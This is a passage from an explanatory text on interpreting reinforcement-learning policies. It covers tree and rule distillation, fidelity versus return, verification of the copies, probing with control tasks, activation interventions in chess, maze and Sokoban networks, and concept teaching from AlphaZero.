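The example supports the exact loss more than it supports VIPER's weights. Trying to move down anywhere else in the corridor also ends the episode with no reward, so the gap between the best and worst actions is 33 at every position from −9 to 9. The weights therefore do not distinguish the one position where the left-moving copy fails.

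### How large the trees are and what they earn

VIPER's trees earned high returns. In a version of cart-pole where the cart also has to travel to the right, a tree with 3 nodes earned the maximum return of 200. The three nodes are one test and two actions, so the tree uses only one of the four inputs. This shows that one input is enough for the task, but the network may still use the other three.

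In Atari Pong, a tree with 769 nodes earned a perfect 21, the same as the network. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for that score. The tree and the network can't be doing the same computation, because the network must first find the ball in images of the screen, whereas the tree receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, or about 96%, but it had 9,757 nodes. Anyone can read a single node, but reading all of them would take days and might still not make clear how the runner moves.

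Bastani and colleagues don't report how often any of these trees agrees with its network. They didn't need to, because they wanted a controller that engineers could check and then use instead of the network. But without agreement figures, the perfect scores are not evidence that the trees explain the networks.

### Proofs about the copy

A tree is much easier to check than a network because it divides the possible states into regions with straight boundaries and takes the same action throughout each region. Bastani and colleagues used this to check a tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player has to keep it off the floor with a paddle. They turned the claim "the ball always gets back up within 40 steps" into a formula of linear inequalities. The program Z3 then searched for any starting state that would make the formula false. The search covers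 infinitely many starting states, which no number of test games could do.

The tree for this game had 31 nodes and had earned the maximum score in its test games. Z3 nevertheless found a state from which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer action in that region, and Z3 then proved, in under 5 seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. (Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.)

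Neither the copy's original fault nor its eventual guarantee therefore applied to the network. As Bastani and colleagues note, the network might lose from some other state that nobody has found. A proof about the copy would apply to the network only if both chose the same action in every state that the proof covers. Showing that they do would require a proof about the network, which the copy was made to avoid.

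Their proof that the cart-pole's pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics. They also tried to prove *stability*, meaning that the system settles back to its target position after a small disturbance. A tree and a network that both earned the full reward of 200 turned out not to be stable, because the reward only requires that the pole doesn't fall. Bastani and colleagues then trained another tree to copy a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion, and proved that this tree was stable for small disturbances. That proof doesn't apply to the neural network, because this tree wasn't trained to copy it.

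The tree was also much faster to verify than a network. For five states in Atari Pong, calculating how far the state could change before the tree picked a different action took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a leading tool for verifying networks at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states with a separately trained network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This speed is a good reason to use the tree as the controller, but it doesn't make the tree a better explanation of the network.

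### Copies that do better than the original

More recent papers do report how often the copy agrees with the network, and their results resemble the corridor example. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran trained networks for 1,000 episodes per game and fitted several kinds of copy to the recorded actions. One kind was *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. In LunarLander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently, the decision tree agreed with one of the networks in 78.0% of states, and logistic regression agreed in 73.0%. But the tree earned only 45.6% of that network's return, while logistic regression earned 198.4%.

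Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when the aim is to explain the network, because a copy that earns twice the network's return must be flying the spacecraft differently.

They also tried a linear regression copy, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the prediction falls halfway between left and right, the copy fires the main engine, even if the situation doesn't call for it. For the same network, this copy's return was −1,471.0% of the original's.

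Some of the high scores in *ReShap* are weaker evidence than they seem. In each of its two Atari games, one network took the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with a single node and no tests matched it perfectly. This doesn't show what the network would do in other states. The other Atari trees test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A neural network computes these features from the image, and nobody has established what feature 13 stands for, so much of how the network gets from pixels to an action remains unexplained. *ReShap* also cuts off the printed trees after three levels to keep them legible, but the fidelity and return figures are for the full trees, so they don't show how well the printed trees match the networks.

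Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, train their copies on a few selected states. They extend SILVER, a method designed for tasks with two actions. It computes the Shapley values of the inputs in every recorded state and groups states with similar values into as many clusters as there are actions. It then looks for a state about halfway between each pair of clusters. Qian and Zhao run the network on each halfway state to get its actual choice, whereas the original method assumed that states in the same cluster lead to the same action. They fit the copy to these halfway states alone. *Ms. Pac-Man* has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the copy learns from only 36 states.

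One of these trees slightly outscored the network it was meant to explain. In another Atari game, RoadRunner, a tree outscored its network although the two agreed in only 54.7% of states. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but scored badly.

A copy that chose the same action as the network in every state would get the same return, apart from luck. So if a copy reliably gets a higher return, the improvement must come from decisions where the two differ, and the copy is wrong as an explanation of those decisions.

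### Copies with continuous actions

A policy that controls a robot joint or an accelerator outputs a value from a continuous range rather than an action from a fixed list. A copy will almost never output exactly the same value as the network, so researchers measure the size of the error instead of counting exact matches, usually as the average squared difference.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree whose questions can combine several inputs, such as whether twice the position plus the velocity is above some threshold. Each path through the tree ends in a formula for the action. The method then merges neighbouring regions where one formula does about as well as two. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules were enough to match the network's return. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x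 − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the position and v the velocity, both rescaled.

The choice of training states also affects this kind of fidelity. A network visits some states far more often than others, especially those near the start of an episode, and a copy fitted to the raw records would be accurate mainly in those states. ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters, then draws training states evenly from the clusters and adds a little noise. In tests on nine control tasks, it usually matched the networks more closely than rival methods did. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that smaller errors did not always mean higher returns, because small deviations add up over an episode. In the task of balancing two linked poles, for example, even a tiny error in the force can make them fall.

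*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) copies a policy by dividing the states into cells and setting the action in each cell with a single linear formula. A cell contains all the states that are closer to its central point than to any other cell's. The algorithm starts with one cell, uses the original policy's Q-function to rate the copy's actions, and adds cells where the ratings are lowest.

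One of their copies, again for Mountain Car, shows how readable such a formula can be. Around the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. If the car stands still at x = −0.5, the force is about −0.64, a push to the left. If the car is moving right at more than about 0.016 at the same position, the force is positive and pushes it to the right. The controller therefore starts by backing up the left slope and then pushes in the direction the car is already rolling.

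Harder tasks need many more formulas. The figures below are averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Network's return | Copy's return | Formulas in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

When Deproost and colleagues placed the new cells at random, the copies needed roughly two to three times as many formulas. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, a copy with 364 randomly placed formulas scored only 195.1, so having more formulas did not bring it up to the network's score.

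Deproost and colleagues guide their method with ratings that use only the Q-value of the copy's action, whereas VIPER's loss subtracts that Q-value from the value of the network's own choice. A hopeless state therefore gets a low rating even if the copy does exactly what the network would do, so some cells may mark dangerous states rather than states where the network's behaviour is complicated. Deproost and colleagues don't measure how closely the formulas match the network's actions, and they concede that the boundaries between cells may be too complex to give any insight.

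### The network, the task and the extra numbers

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows, with an example from outside control, that a copy can match a model closely without capturing what makes the model good. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear copy to the network's predictions. The copy matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for and a perfect fit scores 1. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the copy 0.67, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs 0.78.

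Both linear models have the same form, so simplicity alone can't explain the copy's poor result. The copy was trained on the network's predictions instead of real costs, and it reproduced some of the network's errors but not what made the network accurate. The 8% of variation that the copy missed included much of the network's advantage.

In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in California areas with middling incomes, then tested it both there and in the richest areas. The copy's fidelity was about 0.65 in both cases. But the copy's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middling areas and 0.086 smaller in the richest areas, because the network was much less accurate there. The fidelity score didn't reflect this change. Eshbaugh's networks only predict numbers, but the same could happen to a control policy that meets unfamiliar states.

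Some copies add information that the network may not contain. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises a policy as a graph, with similar states grouped into nodes and arrows for the actions that lead from one group to another. Each node also has estimates of the reward to come and of the *risk*, meaning the expected penalty for breaking safety rules. On two safety benchmarks, the error of the risk estimates stayed below 33.5%.

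The graph marks each action as driven by either the task or safety, but the risk estimates come from a separate network that the researchers train only on the finished policy's observed behaviour. A policy may avoid a wall without computing anything like a risk. If so, "it turned for safety reasons" reasonably describes what the turn achieves but not how the network chose it. The estimates are also averages over all the states in a group, so they can hide one dangerous state among many safe ones.

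Even an inaccurate copy can be useful if it is used only to suggest tests. Shefin and colleagues used their graphs to choose when to disturb an agent, and disturbances at a 50% rate reduced its safety by about 72%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their copies, mirrored them (so that a rule for leaning left became a rule for leaning right) and let the mirrored rules override the network in the corresponding states. With two linked poles, this raised the return by up to 5.0%, which exposed a weakness in how the network handled one side. It brought no improvement in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Both groups ran their tests on the original policy, so the results hold for that policy even if the copy was inaccurate.

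### Measuring whether a copy is readable

A copy helps only if people can read it, and not every tree is readable. Kohler and colleagues point out that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and that many papers assume their trees are interpretable. Because testing this with people is expensive, they look for measurements that could replace a human study.

Kohler and colleagues start from *simulatability*, which is how easily a person could work out the policy's action by hand. They use computing time per action as a proxy for how easily a person could calculate a single action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how easily a person could read the whole policy. The two can differ, because calculating an action with a tree requires following only one route through it, however large the rest may be.

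Software can distort both measurements. A neural network library does thousands of multiplications at once, which no person can do, so a large network may appear as simple as a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore translate every policy into plain Python code that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score even when one had many times more parameters than the other, which contradicts earlier studies with people.

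They produced around 40,000 copies in this way, including trees, linear policies and small neural networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but not on simulated robots or Atari games, even with the best imitation method. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the original network, the typical copy scored roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on the simple tasks, around 0.3 or less on the robots, and 0.2 or less on the Atari games. These figures include deliberately tiny copies, so they understate what a large tree can achieve. Small neural networks tended to score highest on the simple tasks, and trees on the Atari games, where the copies received a list of objects instead of the raw image.

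Kohler and colleagues conclude that no type of policy offers the best balance of readability and return on every task, and that a more readable policy sometimes earns more. However, both of their measurements cover only the copy. A tree with a single question would get an excellent readability score whatever network it came from. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate how interpretable their rules were. These ratings also cover only the copy, and they don't show whether people would agree.

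### Would a faithful copy make the network unnecessary?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation matched the original model completely, she says, it would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the model. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong in some cases, and a user can't know whether the present case is one of them. She concludes that it would be better to use a model people can understand from the start.

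The first half of the argument is hard to dispute for copies. If a small tree chose the network's action in every possible state, engineers could run, read and verify the tree, and delete the network without losing anything. But the agreement figures above range from 54.7% to 82.9%, well short of the 100% this would require.

A copy can be worth using in place of the network even if the two don't agree perfectly. VIPER's repaired Pong tree never loses, which is a good reason to use it even if it often moves the paddle differently from the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also suggest that their rules could replace the networks, and Deproost and colleagues note that small microcontrollers may be unable to run a neural network at all. Once the copy replaces the network, it no longer has to match it, because the copy's rules are now the policy. This argument supports Rudin's recommendation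 on different grounds from hers. But replacing the network doesn't help someone who needs to know why a network already in use, or one that has just caused an accident, acted as it did.

Producing the copy may still require training a network first. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an older method that trains a decision tree for cart-pole directly, without a network to imitate. After 200,000 episodes, the directly trained tree reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200. Newer methods for training trees directly may do better.

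Replacing the network can also reduce performance. Rudin argues that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the inputs are well-chosen, meaningful quantities. The results for cart-pole and Mountain Car fit this claim, and so do those for Pong, but only after the image has been converted into positions and speeds. BipedalWalker's inputs are also meaningful quantities, yet the copies made by Deproost and colleagues lost more than a quarter of the return. This may reflect the limits of linear formulas more than those of readable policies in general, but no tree or rule list in these studies both walks as well as the network and fits on a page.

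A more basic problem with Rudin's dilemma is the assumption that an explanation has to be a complete copy. Many useful explanations aren't, and an explanation can be fully faithful on a limited point without replacing the network. In the made-up cart-pole with a lamp, for example, it is completely true that the network's output doesn't depend on the pole's angle. Knowing this lets an engineer predict that a broken bulb will be a disaster, but nobody could balance a pole with that fact alone, because it doesn't specify which way to push.

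Nick Oh also defends approximate explanations in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), arguing that scientists can learn from a model's behaviour without understanding its whole mechanism, provided they treat the explanation as an approximation and test what it suggests. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used their mirrored rules in much this way. The argument is less reassuring for an operator who has to rely on an explanation of a decision the network is making now, because an overall agreement of 80% doesn't show whether the rules and the network agree on that decision.

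Running a copy alongside the network partly answers that objection. Both are programs, so a computer can compare their actions and raise an alarm whenever they differ, which tells the operator at once that the copy is wrong about the present decision. But the absence of an alarm shows only that the actions match. The wrong explanation of the lamp network would set off no alarm until the bulb burned out.

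## Does the policy use the concepts found in its activations?

Researchers can examine a network's activations, usually with a probe, instead of copying its actions. A probe finds only a correlation between the activations and a concept, which doesn't show that the network uses the concept. For example, a probe may detect from a chess network's activations that the queen is under attack, but the network may have moved the queen for another reason. Few of the studies that find concepts with probes go on to test whether the network uses them.

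### How a probe is trained and scored

To train a probe, a researcher labels a set of inputs with the value of a concept, runs the finished network on them, and records the activations z of one layer. Software then fits a weighted sum

g(z) = w·z + b

to the labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns g(z) into a probability. The probe's score comes from inputs that played no part in the fitting. For a concept with numerical values, the usual score is

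r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value and c̄ its average. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high probe score can be misleading even as evidence that the network has worked out a concept. Any concept defined on a chessboard can be calculated from the board, so the network's input already contains all the information. Later layers can lose some of that information but can't add any, though they can put it into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is, and its score needs a baseline for comparison.

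A probe on layer 10 can be compared with a probe on the raw input. If the raw-input probe does as well, the first ten layers have not made the concept any easier to read. The layer 10 probe can also be compared with a probe on an untrained network, because even random weights turn the input into thousands of new numbers, and some concepts may be easier to read from these than from the input.

The third comparison uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on labels that have nothing to do with the concept. They define

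selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe with 90% accuracy on the concept and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation may account for much of its accuracy. Controls that use random labels and controls that use a random representation can give different results. Hewitt and Liang found that, for identifying parts of speech, one layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

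Random labels are not a perfect control either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task only memorises, so the task is quite unlike the real one. In the experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to an untrained language model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the network, although it is supposed to measure only the probe.

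Shuffling all the labels can also miss a shortcut. In a language model, a probe meant to predict whether an answer will be right might only register how far along the text is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat that control. A chess researcher could similarly shuffle labels only among positions with the same move number, since many concepts are more common late in a game.

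Even a perfect result on these controls doesn't show that the policy uses the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small sequence-processing networks. On a parity task, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, and the controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. This rules out memorisation by the probe, but the results would be the same if the network computed the parity and then never used it.

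### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, and the search uses these to try out continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the chess network to find out whether it had arrived at concepts that people use. (One of them, Vladimir Kramnik, is a former world champion.)

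McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicates. Most of the concepts came from two sources. The conventional chess program Stockfish 8 scores features such as king safety, mobility and threats separately, and they used these scores as labels. They also wrote 116 concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. For the numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000.

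Each of the network's 20 main layers has 16,384 activations. To stop the probes from overfitting, McGrath and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the probes' weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network, from its random starting weights to the end of a million training steps. The results show when in training and in which layer each concept becomes readable.

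Many concepts were hard to read at first and became much easier at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly. Stockfish's overall score for a position began to be readable after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave very similar results. These changes can't come from the probes, because McGrath and colleagues trained every probe in the same way on the same positions.

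It became steadily easier from layer to layer to read whether the player to move was threatened with checkmate. The network therefore represents something about the opponent's possible replies before any search begins. Stockfish's measure of threats, by contrast, was easiest to read in an early layer and then became much harder to read. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or re-encoded it in a way that a weighted sum can't pick up, and a probe can't distinguish between these possibilities.

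Low scores are also ambiguous. Each side's piece count was readable from the raw input, but the difference between the counts became readable only after training. The raw input already contained this difference, since it is just a subtraction, but the penalty on the probe's weights kept the probe from using enough of the input. The same penalty may explain why several concepts involving pawns, which are spread over many squares, scored near zero.

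McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't have to account for such a capture, because Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

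McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts' values to predict the network's estimate of the outcome. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This comes closer to showing that the network uses the concepts, but it is still a correlation.

They acknowledge this limit. Testing on new positions shows that a probe generalises, but a confounding feature that accompanies the concept in human games will also accompany it in the test positions. Changing the position to separate the two is often impossible. If a queen is pinned, shielding its own king from attack, moving it out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept can't change without the other. Changing the activations instead would test the network more directly, but it might produce a combination that never arises in play, and the later layers might then respond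 incoherently.

Researchers can at least test a probe on positions of a different kind from those it was trained on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, did this with another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts on standard positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. With one type of probe, accuracy for knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Across all concepts and probe types, the drop ranged from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

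Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and not on real understanding. Its much weaker play at Chess960 is consistent with this. But probe accuracy could also have dropped on Chess960 because the probes had learned features that accompany the concepts only in standard chess. Training the probes on Chess960 should separate these explanations. It often gave even lower scores, but these may reflect a lack of data, since there were only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% in layer 15, and they describe the later layers as "alien". As with AlphaZero's threats, the network may have already used the concepts by then, or the later layers may encode them differently.

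### Comparing probes with play in Hex

If a network uses a concept, it should play well in positions where the concept decides the game. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested this in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board at 21 stages of training.

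They chose nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Most of the patterns are useful in this way, but two concern moves to avoid. A *dead* cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it, and a *captured* cell is one that a player can make dead.

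For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. The boards without the pattern had the same pieces, but the ones that would form the pattern were scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but cells that were neighbours are no longer next to each other, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. If a probe does better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones, the network must be processing the real boards in a way that depends on the game.

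The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the useful patterns, the agent wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and loses otherwise. For the other two concepts, dead and captured cells, the agent passes if it finishes the game without filling the cell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win, and the probes detected most of them with high selectivity. Results were worse on both measures for the patterns it should avoid. In 25% of the tests, the trained agent still made moves that could not affect the game. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because such a move often does no harm when the result is already settled. The reward therefore gives the agent little incentive to learn the concept, even if a person would find it useful.

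The two kinds of test gave different results for *ladders*, which are forcing sequences along an edge. Probes detected ladder patterns easily, but their selectivity was low, perhaps because the patterns can occur in only a few places on the board. Without the control, ladders would have seemed to be among the best-represented concepts.

During training, the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues think that the search first finds the right moves by trying them out, and that the network then picks up the concepts as it learns to imitate the search. A correct move by the whole agent is therefore weak evidence that the network has a concept, since the search may have found the move without it.

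Agreement between the tests makes it more plausible that the agent uses what the probes find, but doesn't prove it. The agent could pass every behavioural test for a useful pattern by interrupting an opponent's chain that is about to win, so it might be following that general rule. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards as the probe. They also didn't alter any activations, and they leave a causal study to future work.

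### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did alter the activations. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, given an image of the maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

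Mini and colleagues first tried to predict this choice from the maze alone. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a square they call the decision square. A formula using three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The choice therefore depends partly on the layout, and the mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when it is nearby.

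Mini and colleagues then looked for activations that track the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the high values in 11 of these channels followed it. They picked the channels by eye and didn't train a probe, but their finding, like a probe's, is a correlation between activations and a concept.

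To test whether the network uses the channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze, a form of activation patching. If the channels affect the decision only by carrying the cheese's location, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the mouse when it is elsewhere. In 200 mazes, the preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the decision, mostly but not only through the cheese's location. In some of the other 60% of cases, the move may have stayed the same because the old and new locations call for the same first move.

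Mini and colleagues also replaced 11 other channels, chosen at random, and measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. But they also had a larger effect than the random channels when the location stayed the same, and Mini and colleagues concede that the figures are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. The percentages are small partly because they are averaged over the whole maze, including squares where only one direction makes sense.

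In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a channel that tracks the cheese's location, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. This would be hard to explain if the network didn't use the channel.

However, the redirection often failed, and more often when the target was far from the route to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right in most of their examples. They don't report an overall failure rate. In a separate test, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single-number change and 0.695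 when they changed all 11 channels. These are per-move averages, so a score of 0.647 on a ten-step route means about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of taking the direct route without a wrong move, although the mouse could still arrive after a detour.

Moving the real cheese worked better than either change, so the network must also represent its location in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find. Another experiment also suggests that their explanation is incomplete. They recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the vector had no effect. If the vector simply controlled how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

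This network does use the cheese's location as represented in these channels, but it also uses other signals and sometimes heads for the corner anyway. Later researchers have combined probes with interventions in the same way to study robot models, plans in the puzzle game Sokoban, and future moves in chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These studies all looked for concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people may lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

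Their method represents a concept as a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer, much like a probe. It starts from pairs of activations, z⁺ from a case with the concept and z⁻ from a case without it. It then looks for a vector that gives the first a higher score than the second,

v·z⁺ > v·z⁻,

in as many pairs as possible, while keeping most of the weights at zero. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

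Nobody can label examples of a concept that has no name, so Schut and colleagues took the pairs from AlphaZero's search. One half of each pair comes from the line of play the search selected, and the other from a line it rated lower. The resulting vector captures something that distinguishes the better line, but people may be unable to learn it or may already know it, so the researchers applied two filters.

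The *teachability* filter trains an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the stronger version's move choices in positions that score high on the vector. The concept passes if the weaker version then agrees more often with the stronger one in new positions of the same kind. The *novelty* filter finds the main directions in which the activations vary in AlphaZero's games and in human games, then rebuilds the vector from each set of directions. A concept counts as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild it better. This measures novelty only indirectly, because a concept can be rare in recorded human games and still be familiar to strong players.

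In the final test, four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four did better after studying the examples.

Four players are too few to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would gain. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no control group, so the improvement can't confidently be credited to the concepts. The players may have got used to this type of puzzle, learned something general about AlphaZero's style, or received easier puzzles the second time. A control group could have spent the same time studying AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts. If that group had improved just as much, the choice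 of positions would not have mattered.

Even a large, well-controlled improvement would mainly show that people can learn from positions selected with the vector, not that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose its moves. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), Schut treats locating a concept and verifying that it influences the model's behaviour as separate stages. The AlphaZero study tests for influence by strengthening a concept's vector in the activations and looking for an effect on the network's play. Like the change to the maze network, this is steering, and it can show that the moves respond to a strengthened vector. Testing whether AlphaZero also relies on the vector in an ordinary game requires removing it, or replacing it with its value from another position, and checking whether the moves change.

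## How much of a planning algorithm has been recovered?

An experiment can show that a network uses a concept without showing how the concept leads to an action. For example, Mini and colleagues showed that their maze network uses the cheese's location, but not how it turns that location into a route. One of the most complete step-by-step accounts of a trained policy is of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers first studied the network's behavior, then probed its activations, and finally read parts of the algorithm from its weights.

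### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid. The outer squares are always wall, which leaves an 8 × 8 playing area. A policy gets a reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

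Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Unlike AlphaZero, it is "model-free", with no built-in search and no copy of the game's rules for trying out moves.

Most studies examine the DRC(3,3) version, which has three layers with 32 channels each. Every channel holds one number for each square of the board. To update a number, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small grids of weights, called *kernels*, that are the same for every square. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, which makes nine rounds of updating. Each run through the three layers is called a *tick*. The channels keep their contents between moves, which gives the network a memory.

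### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects: a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels of the standard difficulty, compared with 96% for a large network without memory. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with more boxes, up to seven. To give the network more time, the researchers replaced its first few moves with actions that did nothing, so it kept processing the same board. With up to ten of these *thinking steps*, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

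Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. However, the solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

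These results are consistent with planning, but also with a large set of learned rules of thumb whose effects take several ticks to spread across the board. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what changes inside the network during the extra time.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC(3,3) and probed it for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either answer can also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the episode had ended.

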